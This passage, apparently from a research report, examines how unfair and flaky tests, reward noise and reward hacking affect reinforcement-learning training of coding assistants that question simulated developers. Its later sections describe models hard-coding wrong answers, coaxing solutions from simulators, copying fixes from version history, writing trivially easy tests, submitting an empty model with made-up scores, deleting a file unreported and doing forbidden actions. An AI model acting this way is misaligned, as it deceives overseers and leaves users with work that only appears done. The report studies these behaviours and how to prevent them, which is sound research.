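| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on correct results | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on correct and incorrect results | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |

All six models in the main comparison ended with a lower score than they started with. GPT-5 recovered part of its loss because it tended to follow whichever test it had seen last, so a correct result often reversed the effect of an earlier wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse. Both models date from 2025, and the experiment doesn't cover newer ones.

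Chen and colleagues also counted the turns in which a model changed its program to pass a wrong test while still passing all the correct visible ones. They sorted these turns into three types. In the first, the program hard-coded the wrong answer. One prime-number checker, for example, had a special line that returned "True" for zero. In the second, the program added a general-looking rule that fitted the wrong test. In the third, which they called semantic drifting, the program solved a different problem. In one task, the program had to find the least a shopper must pay if he can steal items while the cashier is busy. After a wrong test result, the program let him pay nothing even when he had no time to steal.

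Qwen3 8B changed its program in this way 229 times before training and 855 times after training on correct results. Cases of hard-coding rose from 73 to 435. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, but the scores support this less clearly than the counts. Over eight revisions, the untrained model lost 10.3% of its initial score and the trained one lost 11.8%. Some of the increase in the counts may reflect the model's greater ability, because a program was counted only if it also passed all the correct visible tests, which a more capable model does more often.

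Adding recorded attempts with incorrect results to the training data reduced the count to 85. The model also improved with revision, even though some of the results it was given were wrong. For another model, R1-Distill 8B, the same change reduced the count only from 196 to 119, and its score after eight revisions was still below its first score.

This remedy depends on a correct reward. When the visible result was wrong, the model still earned more by keeping its correct program. But the eleventh test is part of the reward, so training would favour a program that satisfies it. Chen and colleagues' reward would also be vulnerable to such a test. Apart from adjustments for format and improvement, it gives 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for passing at least half. A program that handles everything except the exact message would get 0.2, the same as one that implements neither the grace period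 nor the cap.

### Habits that unfair tests could teach

None of these experiments trained an assistant that could question a developer, so the effect on its questions is a matter of inference.

If the developer knows the exact wording and reveals it when asked, training should favour questions about exact names and formats. Under full-pass reward, an assistant that knows everything about `late_fee` except the error message would gain almost a full point by asking for it. Asking is a good habit when another program reads the message, but most developers would probably find it tiresome to dictate error messages. If enough tests require exact strings, the assistant may learn to ask every developer for them anyway.

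If the developer doesn't know a detail that the tests require, asking brings no reward and the assistant has to guess. Its best guess is usually the most common wording or name. This can be useful because good programmers follow a project's existing conventions. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its agents access to each codebase because nearby code often resolves what looks ambiguous in the description. When the code doesn't resolve it, the tests reward the assistant for remembering the detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

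Tests that cover extra functions may also teach an assistant to build more than the developer wants. In another SWE-Gym task, the hidden tests required a second programming interface that was not in the issue. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 fulfilled the request in the issue and got no reward. The only rewarded attempt went beyond the request. An assistant trained on many such tasks could learn to add features without checking whether anyone needs them.

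A wrong test can even reduce the assistant's reward for following the developer's honest answer. Suppose one of the three grace-period tests expects a fee of 6 on the third day, while the other two correctly expect no fee on the first and second. If the assistant doesn't ask about the grace period, its code charges from the first day, passing the wrong test and failing the other two. If it asks and follows the developer's answer, its code passes those two and fails the wrong one. Under pass-rate reward, asking now adds 0.1 instead of 0.3. Under full-pass reward, the assistant can succeed only by ignoring what the developer told it about the third day.

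### Making the tests fair

An unfair test is hard to spot by reading the reference program, because that program passes it. Dan and colleagues therefore had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, try to solve each edited task from its instructions alone. They kept an edit only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

The same idea could work for simulated developers with two checks. First, a coding agent gets everything the developer knows and tries to pass the tests. Repeated failures on the same test suggest that a detail is missing or that the test is too narrow or wrong. Next, the agent gets only the opening request and has to question the developer. If it now fails tests it passed before, the developer probably isn't revealing enough. Each check would need several attempts, since an agent can also fail through its own mistakes or pass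 by luck.

Most of the 119 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired for unstated requirements needed only a short addition, such as an exact value or a function's signature. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, one extra sentence raised the number of successes on one task from zero to seven out of eight attempts. In a conversational task, this sentence could go into the simulated developer's information instead of the opening request. The assistant could then earn the reward on a previously impossible test, but it would have to ask for the missing detail.

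Not every task can be repaired this way. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair 588 tasks, but only 184 passed a second audit and a check that the addition didn't give away the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests checked details of how the reference fix was written, because explaining those details would have revealed the solution.

**Accepting other solutions.** If the developer doesn't care about the wording, it makes more sense to change the test. Without its last assertion, the eleventh test would accept any `ValueError`, and the simulated developer would only have to be told that negative days are an error. But the test would also accept an error with an empty message, so a better version might require the message to mention `days_late`.

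Dan and colleagues refused to relax tests to fit the instructions because that would change what their benchmark measures. This objection matters less for training data, which doesn't need to produce scores comparable with earlier ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues reward questions for being answerable. This could stop the assistant from asking about a message the developer doesn't know, but the assistant would still lose reward for getting the message wrong.

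When neither repair is practical, the trainer could leave the unfair assertion out of the reward and keep the rest of the task. Zhang and colleagues tried this on finished rollouts, though not in training. On 20 tasks where they could remove every suspicious assertion, 30% of the attempts that had received zero reward passed without those assertions.

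## Flaky tests and noise in the reward

A flaky test can reject a program on one run and accept it on the next with no change to the code, whereas an unfair test rejects it every time. Masud and colleagues class test results as deterministic rewards. That is nearly true for a function like `late_fee` that only does arithmetic, but less true for real repositories, whose tests start threads, call servers and leave files behind.

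### Where flakiness comes from

Suppose `late_fee` read its cap from a shared settings table, and one hidden test changed the cap to 60 without changing it back. The test that expects a fee of 50 would pass if it ran before that test and fail if it ran after. This is an order dependency caused by shared state. *Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?* (2023) lists other causes. A test may check the result of a background job before the job has finished. It may use random numbers without a fixed seed (the number that determines the random sequence), need a network that is down or busy, or expect a particular order from an unordered collection.

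The most common cause of flakiness depends on how researchers find the tests. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) attributes 59% of observed flakiness to test order and 28% to the infrastructure that ran the tests. Networks and randomness caused most of the remaining 13%, in equal parts. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) covers 53 tests that developers had already repaired, of which 33.9% involved waiting for background operations and 24.5% involved other problems with parallel execution. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review, cites an early study of repaired tests in which test order accounted for only 12% of cases. Developers who always run their tests in the same order may never notice an order dependency, so it rarely shows up among repairs.

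Published flakiness rates often measure the share of test failures that are flaky, not the share of tests. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites a range of 2–16% for large software projects, and *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2022) cites about 13% for projects on GitHub. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular test fails at random.

Li and colleagues reran each candidate training task three times and discarded those with inconsistent results, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, another collection of GitHub tasks. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues ran the tests in SWE-rebench 50 times and traced most inconsistencies to external services and floating-point inaccuracies. They kept 7,249 of 21,336 tasks, but they also filtered for difficulty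 and quality, so we can't tell from these totals how many tasks were flaky.

### The effect of a one-percent failure rate

Suppose each of ten hidden tests fails at random on 1% of its runs, independently of the others. Correct code then passes all ten with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, so if the reward requires passing every test, about one correct program in ten gets 0. A group of eight correct rollouts involves 80 test runs, and the chance that at least one rollout gets 0 is $1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 0.55$.

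If all eight programs in a GRPO group are correct, the group should leave the model unchanged. But if a flaky test fails exactly one of them, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. GRPO then gives the failed rollout an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. This makes every question the assistant asked in the failed conversation less probable, however useful it was.

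Pass-rate reward does not help here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so produces the same advantages as it does under full-pass reward. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, would give the unlucky rollout an advantage of −0.0875 under pass-rate reward and −0.875 under full-pass reward.

A flaky test could have failed any of the eight rollouts by chance, so these errors average out to zero over many groups, but they still move the model's parameters randomly. This random movement grows as training succeeds, because groups in which every program is correct become more common.

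The calculation assumes independent failures, which is pessimistic when failures share a cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) examines flaky tests that fail together. If all ten tests relied on one server that was down for 1% of rollouts, correct code would pass 99% of the time, and only about 8% of groups would contain a failure. If the server went down for a whole group at once, all eight rollouts would get zero under full-pass reward, which wastes computation but doesn't give the model a misleading training signal.

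### When the better assistant still scores higher

Let $q$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of rollouts with correct code. Let $s$ be the chance that correct code passes and $r$ the chance that wrong code passes. Correct programs contribute $sq$ to the observed success rate and wrong ones contribute $r(1-q)$, so

$$\text{observed success} = sq + r(1-q) = r + (s-r)\,q$$

With $s = 0.904$ and $r = 0.01$, an assistant that is right 60% of the time has an observed success rate of 54.6%, and one that is right 50% of the time has a rate of 45.7%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 9, but the better assistant stays ahead whenever $s > r$ and both values are the same for the two assistants.

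Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding result for GRPO. In a large group, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by

$$\frac{s-r}{\sqrt{o(1-o)}}$$

where $o$ is the observed success rate. With the same $s$ and $r$, noise reduces this difference from 2.00 to 1.79 on a task the assistant solves half the time. On a task it solves 95% of the time, the difference falls from 4.59 to 2.57. Flaky tests therefore weaken the signal most on tasks that the assistant has nearly mastered.

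Grading errors can reverse the ranking of two assistants when the error rate depends on what the assistant does. Suppose one assistant is right 80% of the time, but its code is slow and 30% of its correct programs exceed the time limit. Another is right 65% of the time, but its code is fast and 2% of its correct programs time out. If no wrong program passes, the first has an observed success rate of 56% and the second 63.7%, so training would favour the habits of the less accurate assistant.

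Memory limits have a similar effect in evaluations. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares several limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in which a coding agent works in its own container. When the system killed any container that exceeded its recommended resources, the rate of infrastructure errors was 5.8%, compared with 0.5% without limits. Removing the limits also raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. On one statistics task, some models started by installing large data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others used Python's standard library for the mathematics. The effect was smaller on 227 SWE-bench problems, where a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by 1.54 points. In training, strict limits would reward code that uses little memory, whether or not the developer cared about memory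 use.

Conversation length could matter in the same way. Rad and colleagues' training software gave zero reward to answers that it cut off at the token limit. Under that rule, a simulated developer's long answers could use up the limit before the assistant had written any code, and the assistant would lose its reward. When a checker used by Egashira and colleagues rejected correct arithmetic answers that contained a certain formatting mark, the model first stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic about as well as usual. An assistant that lost reward for long conversations might similarly stop asking questions, which would do far more damage than dropping a formatting mark.

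### Experiments with deliberate noise

To test their theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They drew eight rollouts per problem and flipped the correct pass or fail verdicts at chosen rates. The table shows the percentage of 594 held-out problems the model solved on its first attempt after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

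| Correct code passes ($s$) | Wrong code passes ($r$) | $s-r$ | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16 |

The model improved even when 70% of its correct programs failed, but it collapsed once wrong code passed more often than correct code. In the ten-test example, $s-r$ is about 0.89, so by this table the loss should be around one point. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that $s$ is well above $r$ for real but weak test suites.

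At $s-r = 0.3$, false passes did more harm than false fails. This is mildly encouraging for full-pass reward, under which flaky tests mostly produce false fails. One random failure rejects a correct program, while a wrong program is accepted only if every test it should fail passes by chance.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) came closer to modelling flaky tests by flipping the results of individual tests. They trained Qwen3 8B with pass-rate reward on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three tests, and compared four kinds of noise, each with a 10% flip probability. The score is the average test reward on 90 held-out problems, including a penalty for a missing code block.

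| What flips together | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 0.883 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.881 |
| All results of one rollout | 0.863 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 |

In all four noisy versions, a program that truly passes a fraction $x$ of its tests gets an average reward of $0.1 + 0.8x$. The versions differ in how much they distort comparisons within a group. Flipping every result in a group reverses all its advantages, so 90% of groups move the model in the right direction and 10% move it equally hard in the wrong one, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. Flipping results separately can make a worse program score higher than a better one while the rest of the group stays in order.

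Separate flips led to a loss of about three points, but its size is uncertain because that row and the two above it come from only two training runs each. The rate was also high. With ten tests and full-pass reward, a 10% failure rate on each test would reject 65% of correct programs. At that rate, the choice between the two rewards matters much more than at 1%.

**Slower learning or lower final accuracy.** Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that as long as $s$ exceeds $r$, noise slows learning but the model eventually reaches the same accuracy. Their training runs were too short to show this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the reward while training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Drawing many more rollouts per problem did not recover the accuracy lost to these errors.

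The penalty that keeps a GRPO model close to its earlier copy may explain part of the disagreement. Noise weakens the reward signal but leaves the penalty at full strength, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Rad and colleagues' equations lead to the same conclusion when the penalty is included, but they ran their experiments without it.

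*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or includes this penalty. In one mathematics experiment in the review, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 75.85% to 72.02%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance for noise may not extend to other model families.

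*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier work overstated this tolerance, because some supposedly noisy training data contained many correct labels and because real checkers usually repeat the same mistakes rather than err at random. The second objection applies to some flaky tests. An order-dependent test that always runs after the test that breaks it fails every time during training, so it has the same effect as any other unfair test.

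None of these experiments used conversations with a simulated developer. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of verifier errors in agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps. Golubev and colleagues trained a model on such tasks, but they removed the flaky tests first and didn't measure the harm those tests would have done. With a simulated developer, variation in the developer's answers would add to the noise from the tests.

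### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows $s$ and $r$, simple algebra removes the average error. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward $\tilde{R}$ with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - r}{s - r}$$

Adjusting the rewards for noise makes correct code earn 1 on average and wrong code earn 0. Ordinary GRPO cancels this adjustment when it rescales the rewards within each group. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use Dr. GRPO, or divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation.

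In tests of the Dr. GRPO version on GSM8K with known error rates, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2% at $s = 0.8$ and $r = 0.1$, compared with 74.3% for training without noise. At $s = 0.5$ and $r = 0.4$, it raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%. Under the milder noise, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% that model reached with noise-free rewards.

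That last result suggests the correction does something besides removing errors. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average cancels the shift by $r$, so only the division by $s-r$ remains. With $s-r = 0.7$, the correction multiplies every advantage by about 1.43, which gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. A run with perfect rewards and the same extra weight would show how much of the gain comes from the weighting. For the ten tests with a 1% failure rate, the correction would strengthen the reward signal by about 12%, but it wouldn't reveal which rollout had failed because of a flaky test.

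El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their data to estimate unknown error rates. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, they used a learned reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs. Correcting the reward for the estimated error rates raised accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% for one model and from 8.55% to 8.68% for another.

In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) propose a similar "backward" correction and a "forward" one that needs only the rate of false fails. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai, Wang and Liu estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second model. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. For flaky tests,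 a trainer can rerun the rejected code instead, which also corrects the individual reward.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedies below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive when each rollout needs a full repository.

| Remedy | Cost | What it fixes | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random seeds | Almost nothing | Unseeded randomness | Rejects correct code that draws random numbers in a different order |
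| Recorded network responses and pinned packages | Setup for each task | Outages and changed packages | Fails code that sends a request nobody recorded |
| A clean state for every test | Startup time for each test | Leftover shared state | Breaks tests that need an earlier test to run first |
| More memory and time | Fewer rollouts per machine | Killed containers and timeouts | Hides wasteful code |
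| Removing unstable tests | Many runs before training | Flakiness that those runs reveal | Leaves requirements unchecked |
| Rerunning failed tests | Extra runs throughout training | Brief random failures | Accepts unreliable code |

Isolating tests looks like the best starting point, since test order accounts for more than half of the flakiness in the Python figures. Of the 4,461 order-dependent tests in that study, 3,168 were "victims", which pass alone but fail after certain other tests. Isolation won't fix the 738 "brittles", which fail alone because they depend on something an earlier test sets up. Li and colleagues addressed outside causes with a fixed copy of the required packages and recorded web responses. Anthropic found that allowing three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% without significantly changing the success rate.

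Running tests three times in advance is not enough to find most of the flaky ones. If a task has ten tests that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that none of them fails in three runs. With 50 runs, that chance falls to 0.7%. If only one of the ten tests is flaky, there is still about a 61% chance that it passes all 50 runs.

An exhaustive search for flaky tests takes a lot of computation. *Systemic Flakiness* uses data from 24 Java projects, whose test suites other researchers had run 10,000 times each. Those runs took more than five years of computing time and revealed 810 flaky tests. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cautions that even 10,000 runs don't guarantee finding a test that fails about once in 10,000. Training can tolerate failures that rare, since a suite with ten such tests would wrongly fail a rollout in fewer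 than 1% of groups of eight correct rollouts.

Removing a flaky test can do more harm than keeping it. Without the only cap test in `late_fee`, asking about the cap would get no reward, whereas a 1% failure rate would barely weaken the reward for asking, so repairing the test is better. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and Erfan, 2026) provides 1,115 flaky tests with scripts that reproduce each failure and apply a known fix. A trainer could use them to check an isolation method before relying on it.

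If the trainer reruns each failed test once and accepts a pass on the second run, a test that fails correct code 1% of the time rejects it once in 10,000 times. Correct code then passes all ten tests 99.9% of the time, and the share of groups of eight correct programs in which at least one is rejected drops from 55% to 0.8%. Correct programs need an average of one extra test run per ten rollouts. Wrong programs also trigger reruns, which add little time for a short function but a lot for a repository whose tests take minutes. An immediate rerun doesn't help if the test failed because of a server that is still down.

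The instability may also come from the assistant's own code. A program with two threads that sometimes overwrite each other's results can fail a good test, and counting a pass on a rerun would reward the bug. Running the reference program several times under the same conditions helps distinguish a flaky test from flaky code. If the reference program passes every time and the assistant's program doesn't, the failure should probably count.

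## Passing the tests without doing the task

An assistant can submit a `late_fee` that passes every hidden test without having learned to ask useful questions. It can get the simulated developer to describe the whole reference program, or find a copy of that program on disk. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

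Better tests would catch the wrong code in an accidental false pass, but they don't help when the assistant gets its answer from a finished program, because that code may be entirely right. This habit is useless with a real developer, who has no finished program to describe or leave where the assistant can find it. An assistant can also earn undeserved reward by making the check easier to pass.

### Hints from the simulated developer

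ColBench's simulated developer is a language model with the reference program in its prompt. Only instructions keep it from giving the program away, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it follows them. If some way of phrasing a request gets it to list every rule at once, rollouts with that phrasing pass more tests, and GRPO makes the phrasing more probable. A broad question like "are there any special cases?" is sensible to ask a person, but it is a hack if it works only because the language model is bad at withholding an answer in its prompt.

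In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in tool-use tasks. A simulated customer makes a request, and the assistant fulfils it by calling tools that change a database. The reward depends on how close the database comes to the correct final state. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, at temperature 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other.

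Temperature controls how varied a model's text is. A temperature of $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two possible next words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$, those become about 98% and 2% at $T = 0.1$. The low-temperature customer therefore gives nearly the same reply each time it gets the same message.

In the low-temperature run, where the customer was predictable, the assistant earned higher rewards, and sooner. Zeng, Lu and colleagues then tested both assistants on τ²-Bench. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the low-temperature assistant kept its high scores throughout training. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score on the retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The high-temperature assistant stayed stable or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the low-temperature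 one.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues conclude that the first assistant had learned to exploit its customer, for example with phrasings that draw out extra hints. The curves fit that explanation, but they also fit one in which the assistant got used to one customer's way of speaking and misunderstood another's. The paper includes no conversation in which the assistant extracts a hint. Measuring how much the customer revealed per reply as training went on would help to distinguish the two explanations.

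Neither the training reward nor a test with the same simulator showed the decline, so someone training a coding assistant would need to test it regularly during training with a second simulated developer to notice one. The incentive to exploit the simulator is probably stronger in ColBench, because its simulated developer has the complete answer and one careless reply can give the assistant the entire reward. The customer in *LOGIGEN*, by contrast, has a description of what it wants, without tool names or procedures, and never sees the correct final database.

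A higher temperature makes it harder for the assistant to rely on one fixed phrasing, but it doesn't stop the simulated developer from oversharing. Zeng, Lu and colleagues also suggest using several different models as simulators, with different personalities and occasional interruptions. Giving the developer only the issue text addresses the leak more directly, as does King and Flanigan's revision step. But they tested that step with assistants that were already trained, and an assistant that trains against it for thousands of conversations might find phrasings that get past it.

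### Answers left in the environment

An assistant that works in a real repository can search it for the solution. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on several kinds of tasks at once. In CodeWorld, one of its environments, the model must build a feature across several files from a requirements document, and it is rewarded only if all the tests pass.

In one early run, the model recovered the reference solution from its environment in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones. A rollout with a recovered solution was therefore about 3.5 times as likely to earn reward as the average rollout. An advantage this large would have made the behavior more common as training went on.

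In a Django task from SWE-bench, the model found the fix in the project's version history. In CodeWorld, it copied code from files left over from an earlier build. In a third case, it took the code from a parallel copy of the source and then fixed the import errors.

The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination, which it defines as covering information that goes beyond what the evaluation's designers intended and that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting. Good programmers read a project's history all the time, but doing so counts as cheating here under the second condition, because nobody has written the fix yet in the situation the task imitates.

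Such a leak is particularly harmful when the assistant is supposed to ask questions. If a copy of the reference program is on disk, the assistant can read the grace period, the cap and even the untested rule for negative balances there. Asking the user then adds no information, and training teaches the assistant to search for a finished answer.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues closed the leaks they had found. They removed the version history that exposed fixes, the build files, the installed copies of the projects and the parallel source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored the protected originals, so that the model's changes couldn't affect the verdict. They give no rate for the repaired environment, so it isn't clear how often the model found another way to pass without doing the task.

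Trainers could use vague requests to look for remaining leaks, though none of these projects describes doing so. If the submitted `late_fee` caps the fee at exactly 50 and the developer never mentioned a cap, the assistant either guessed the number or got it from somewhere it shouldn't have. A trainer could count such cases across many tasks with equally arbitrary details. ColBench is less exposed to such leaks because its assistant has no files to search during the conversation.

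### Making the check easier

An assistant that writes its own tests can choose ones that are easy to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MONA* by having Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten unit tests for a short Python problem, then write code that had to pass them. They trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 others for evaluation, each with separate tests that the model didn't write.

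A second copy of Gemini rated the model's tests for validity and correctness, but deliberately not for coverage. The reward for the code was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, and this counted ten times as much as the rating. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that all expected the same answer. For `late_fee`, it could have written ten tests with invoices one to three days late. Each would correctly expect a fee of 0, so a function containing only `return 0` would pass them all.

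The measured reward rose while the score on the separate tests was poor. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

Two details of the design encouraged this result. The reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character of code, which typically lowered it by between 0.2 and 1.0. Passing every test added 1, so shortening the program could raise the reward as much as making it work, and a program can be very short if its tests are easy. The prompt also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it had little left to learn on such problems. The experiment shows that a model can discover this hack without anyone suggesting it, but it doesn't show how readily a model would do so with tests as the only reward.

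The proposed fix changes what each step learns from. If $r_{\text{test}}$ is the rating of the tests and $r_{\text{code}}$ is the reward for the code, the test-writing step is trained to increase

$$0.1\,r_{\text{test}} + r_{\text{code}} \quad \text{(ordinary)} \qquad\qquad 0.1\,r_{\text{test}} \quad \text{(MONA)}$$

With MONA, a model gains nothing by writing easy tests, because the test-writing step gets no credit for the code that follows. The measured reward was lower than with ordinary training, but the code did better on the separate tests. In longer tasks, an overseer has to supply the missing foresight by judging in advance whether a step will be useful, and that judgment must not depend on the actual outcome. In a separate experiment with loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues based the judgment on a frozen model's completion of the task, and the hacking returned.

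In a conversation, MONA would stop an early question from earning credit from the final tests, so an overseer would have to score the questions instead. CLARITI's rubric comes close to this, but *COLLABLLM*'s method does not qualify because its scores depend on how sampled continuations turn out. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and would increase monitoring first.

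Hidden tests also leave less to fix. ColBench's tests exist before the conversation starts, so nothing the assistant says can make them easier. If it persuaded the simulated developer that a cap was unnecessary, code without the cap would still fail its test. If the assistant and the developer instead agreed on the tests during the conversation, the assistant could again make them easier.

### How often models cheat

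*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts when an honest solution was available. The models worked with a command line and Python on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The prompt didn't mention cheating. Each model got 40 tasks of six steps, plus 35 sequences of linked steps. Fixed rules flagged suspicious actions in the logs of these runs. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and confirmed shortcuts in 47.

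In one run, OpenAI's o3 found an index of precomputed answers next to the log files and copied it. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up scores. The table shows how often some of the models cheated. The harder versions take more work to solve honestly but have the same shortcuts.

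| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero was then trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, while V3 was trained mainly by imitation. Thaman treats the difference in cheating between them as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with cheating. The difference may also come from R1-Zero's lack of imitation training, since imitating well-behaved examples could suppress shortcuts.

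Cheating became much more common in sequences of at least five steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the model can't verify by itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman thinks this makes shortcuts more attractive. If so, hidden tests can themselves encourage cheating. But sequences of much simpler tasks showed a similar trend, so length may explain part of the increase.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking score covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra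 cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

These rates aren't comparable with Thaman's, because Gray Swan counts more kinds of behaviour. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. This is bad behaviour, but it has little to do with gaming a test. The wide range of rates still shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model.

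Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in cybersecurity evaluations, counting any action outside the permitted scope or against the rules. AISI used a language model to check each full record of reasoning and actions. That model may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but then carried them out.

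All three measurements come from evaluations of finished models. The CodeWorld figures are closer to the situation here because they come from a model in training, but none of this work involved a simulated developer with unstated requirements.

### What hiding the tests protects against

Hidden tests prevent the simplest kind of cheating, in which the program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. MONA doesn't prevent this when the tests are visible, because the cheating takes only one step. ColBench runs its tests only once, so the assistant also can't work out what they check by submitting repeatedly.

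Tests that run code are also harder to fool than a lenient judge. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues included office tasks in their training, graded partly by language models. One rollout got full reward despite 90 malformed tool calls, all rejected by the system, over 144 turns. Two steps later, such errors affected every office-task rollout in the batch, and the reward soon collapsed. Training stayed stable only after several fixes, the last of which ended a rollout with zero reward at its first malformed call.

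Hidden tests are usually just left out of the assistant's transcript, and they still have to run against the submitted program. If the tests and the program share a process or a file system, the program may be able to read the expected results or interfere with the test runner. Keeping the tests secret during the conversation doesn't prevent this, so the trainer has to isolate the program when it runs.

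Thaman's results suggest that isolation is worth the effort. Stricter checks, protected files, varied intermediate outputs and less file access together reduced the cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. However, these were finished models, and a model in training keeps getting rewarded for exploiting any gap that remains.

Repeated training on the same tasks can also teach the assistant to memorize answers. If the `late_fee` request comes up in many passes through the data, some rollouts will eventually guess a cap of 50 and pass, and GRPO will reinforce the guess. The assistant can then learn to use 50 for this request and stop asking what the cap is. Neither secret tests nor a well-isolated test runner prevents this, but a drop in performance on new tasks would reveal it.

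## How far the training carries over to other simulated developers and real ones

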